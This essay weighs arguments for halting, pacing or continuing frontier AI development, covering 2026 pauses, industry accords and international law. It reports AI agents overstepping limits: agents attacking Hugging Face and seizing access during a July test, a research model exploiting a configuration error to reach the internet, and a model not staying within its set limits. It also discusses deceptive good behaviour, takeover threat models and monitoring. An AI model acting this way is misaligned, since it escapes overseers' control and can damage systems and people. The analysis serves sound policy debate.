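### Halt, pace, adapt or look elsewhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the same institute as Bourgon, want governments to halt the race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers train a modern system until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweet food because it was full of energy, and people later invented sweeteners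 with no energy in them. A superintelligence would pursue whatever odd goals it ended up with, and people who tried to interfere would be in its way. Nobody would survive to learn from the failure, as engineers normally do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips.

This argument explains how a machine might come to have purposes of its own, which Wiener did not do when he compared machines to Greek slaves. Its weakness is that the title presents the conclusion as certain. If the argument needs four steps and each has a 90 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all four are right is about 66 percent. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need certainty to justify a halt, because a chance of a few percent might be enough if a halt could work.

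In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. Employees of AI companies had called for this in an open letter in July 2026, two months before he took up the idea. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is better than Turing's because it has a date. But it is about what agents will be able to do, so a year without such an attack would not refute it. Damage on that scale would also fall well short of the robot takeover feared in the 1950s.

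He thinks the proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have answered "what would you do with the extra time?" He compares studying the alignment of those models, meaning whether they act as people intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. A sceptic in 1955 could have used the same argument against research on control. The argument is a good reason for delaying when there is something to study, but it also requires people to recognise the right moment before it passes.

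Amodei rejects calls for a halt. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the third reason more than he argues for it. Careful operation solves most problems with today's systems, but that doesn't show it will be enough for a superintelligence.

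Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because companies, hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise their work around a new tool. They argue that a business will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, so a machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They recommend *resilience*, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its source, such as repairing weak software, reporting accidents and giving defenders good AI tools. They oppose confining AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies to make no mistakes.

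Their argument about deployment is strong against the bottle factory but weaker against the July incident, because OpenAI had not put those agents in charge of anything. The agents took what access they could during a test, before any customer had used the model.

The fourth position is that talk of takeover draws attention away from harms people can already see. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) classes lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power as observable risks. He classes misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as speculative, and his table lists "None observed" for both. He argues that people should be more sceptical of an intelligence explosion because none has happened in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He also says that the fear helps large companies, which can present themselves as the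 only ones competent to handle the risk.

The sixty years prove little, because for most of them machines were too weak for the warning to apply. El Louadi has better evidence in the record of training since 2012. Developers increased their computing power enormously, and performance improved smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. He adds that spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores on that test can't go above 100. With invented starting scores of 40 and 88 percent, for example, the 16.1-point gain would reduce errors by 27 percent and the 3.6-point gain would reduce them by 30 percent, so by that measure progress would not have slowed.

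Yann LeCun, who compared fears of AI to fears of coffee, holds that making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they learn to predict text without gaining a sound understanding of the physical world or an ability to plan. He expects other methods to get there eventually, so his argument mainly concerns when human-level AI will arrive and whether safety research on today's models will help with later ones.

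People on every side accuse the others of having a financial interest. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compared AI companies to tobacco companies and expected them to deny the danger because their income depended on it. By 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, was warning about the danger, and critics suspected a different motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before its June report. When Amodei announced a delay in November, the company's shares rose about 9 percent, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. As with IBM's reassurances in 1960, a possible financial motive is only a reason to check the argument.

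### Whether today's misbehaviour tells us about stronger systems

Amodei argues that later agents with the same misalignment as the July agents, but more ability, could do catastrophic damage. El Louadi disagrees. He classes alignment problems in current models as ordinary engineering faults, and says that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. He wrote before the incidents of 2026, and even if failures become rarer, average damage can rise if each failure does more harm. If one run in 1,000 does $1,000 of damage, the average is $1 per run. If the next model fails half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the average rises to $5.

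Yudkowsky and Soares are less reassured than anyone by good behaviour, since a system that understood its situation might behave well only until it no longer had to. Their position is hard to test, because if misbehaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no observation of behaviour alone can change their minds. A reliable way of inspecting a system's goals from the inside, checked against its later behaviour, could provide a test.

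Narayanan and Kapoor see the July incident as mostly a failure of ordinary security, and OpenAI's repairs give their view some support. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new barriers between the company's experiments and the internet, and automatic monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying, whereas in July the alarm took eight days. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches, a substantial but manageable amount.

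Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models then used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. This was a month after the company had described its new barriers. The incident could mean that ordinary security works and OpenAI had not finished installing it, or that capable agents will keep finding gaps the engineers missed.

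### Whether a warning would come in time

If AI spreads slowly, people will see small accidents before large ones and can correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this argument, as Adam Thierer does for technology in general. Amodei worries that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people can understand the results. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the decisive failure may come without a smaller one first.

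Amodei proposes a legal limit on how quickly companies can use AI models to build better ones. Gupta reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable one. He compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Even if machines did all the research instantly, a company could go through only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. The rule wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so it would protect people only if those improvements were modest. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites AI safety experts who think Amodei's proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

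A limit tied to ability would avoid this problem, but someone has to measure ability. OpenAI has proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and has published its own figures even though they help its competitors. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differed little on this measure from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

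### Whether anyone could coordinate restraint

Restraint should be easier to arrange when few people can do the work, as it was for recombinant DNA. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the most advanced work, and that their rivals' leaders backed Amodei's September essay. But much more money is involved than in 1974. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

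In June, Anthropic itself said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists what this would take: a way for companies to confirm that their rivals had stopped, an agreed threshold for what counts as too fast, and a body with the authority to call a pause. None of these existed. Amodei's first step in September was a partial remedy, in which independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees and could report whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.

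Governments are a bigger obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Alberto, China's leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". The plan calls for China's cooperation, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves an American lead, although that lead would also let American companies slow down without falling behind. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this doesn't require either of them to slow down.

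Elon Musk suggested a less demanding form of restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help against criminals who misuse a model, but it would not have helped in July, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers.

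### What should change their minds

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. Unless he does, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its word. The table suggests findings that ought to change each side's view, judging by the reasons each side gives.

| Position | Finding that should move its holders |
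|---|---|
| Halt | Researchers can read a system's goals from the inside, and their predictions hold up as systems become more capable |
| Pace | The time gained produces no better safeguards, which favours a halt, or careless rivals use it to take the lead, which favours going on |
| Normal technology | Agents repeatedly defeat well-run security, or gain lasting control of systems that nobody had given them |
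| Speculative distraction | An AI system improves its successors over several rounds with nobody directing the work |

Narayanan and Kapoor shouldn't change their view much because of a failure in one badly secured laboratory, but they should if the same failure happened in three well-secured ones. If AI improved itself over several rounds without human direction, El Louadi would have to move recursive self-improvement out of his speculative level, though he could leave misaligned superintelligence there for now.

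### The restraint tried in 2026

In 1955 nobody held back computers for fear of losing control of them. In 2026 companies did so several times.

| Action | Place on the ladder of measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run (August) | Temporary pause, limited to certain work |
| OpenAI requires extra monitoring of its model Astra after finding that it may be dangerous in cyberattacks (August) | Monitoring, triggered by a stated finding |
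| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (August) | Temporary pause, limited to certain work |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Temporary pause |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Limit triggered by a finding |
| Six companies sign a White House accord (September) | Monitoring, with safety conditions to follow |
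| Anthropic delays its next large model (November) | Temporary pause |

OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and product work also continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

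The September pause covered more work and lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The condition for ending it was sensible, since OpenAI first tightened its security and cut off the models' internet access. But OpenAI set that condition itself and decided when it had met it.

In late September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. The company withheld a product because of a bad test result, which is how a triggered limit should work. But like Musk's proposal, withholding a release protects the public from the product without reducing the risks of testing it.

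Anthropic's delay in November comes closest to what Amodei recommends. According to UA.News, the company put off *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees were following them, and the company said it had repaired over 18,000 internal weaknesses. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will recover part of the lost time. The delay does well on two of the tests for restraint, because people are using the time to learn something and the delay has a condition for ending. It can't show that rivals will follow. Six weeks is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thought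 would greatly reduce the danger.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

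The accord had no published timetable for these controls until 3 December, when the White House announced several deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Those controls address what went wrong in July. But Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will work out the details through their own industry group. None of the announced measures requires anyone to slow down.

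Stronger measures remain proposals. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and testing, with power to block a dangerous model. On the day his November essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill is the strongest of these proposals, but it would still allow the sale of today's AI systems.

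### Whether international law already requires action

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments aren't free to leave the regulation of AI to companies. They maintain that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now covers threats to human existence as well as to the environment. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life, which can mean acting against a danger that private companies create. Since experts agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, the professors conclude that states have a duty to regulate it even without scientific certainty.

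Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Its legal status is also uncertain. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law.

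The factual premise is even weaker. Almost any risk is above zero, so a duty that rests on this alone would revive the catastrophe principle and would also oblige states to guard against the dangers of restraint. The European court that upheld the ban on Pfizer's feed additive asked for scientific evidence that the danger existed. A lawyer could make a stronger case today by citing the incidents of 2026, which show that companies can lose control of their systems for days. Those incidents would support a duty to require monitoring and secure testing. A duty to halt development would be much harder to justify, because the evidence for an irreversible takeover is still indirect.

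Even if the duty exists, governments can choose how to meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that investing in resilience is enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares could say that only a treaty to halt development would satisfy it. The duty would also be hard to enforce, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The argument is more likely to matter in national courts and parliaments, where someone can ask a government to explain why it has relied on voluntary promises.
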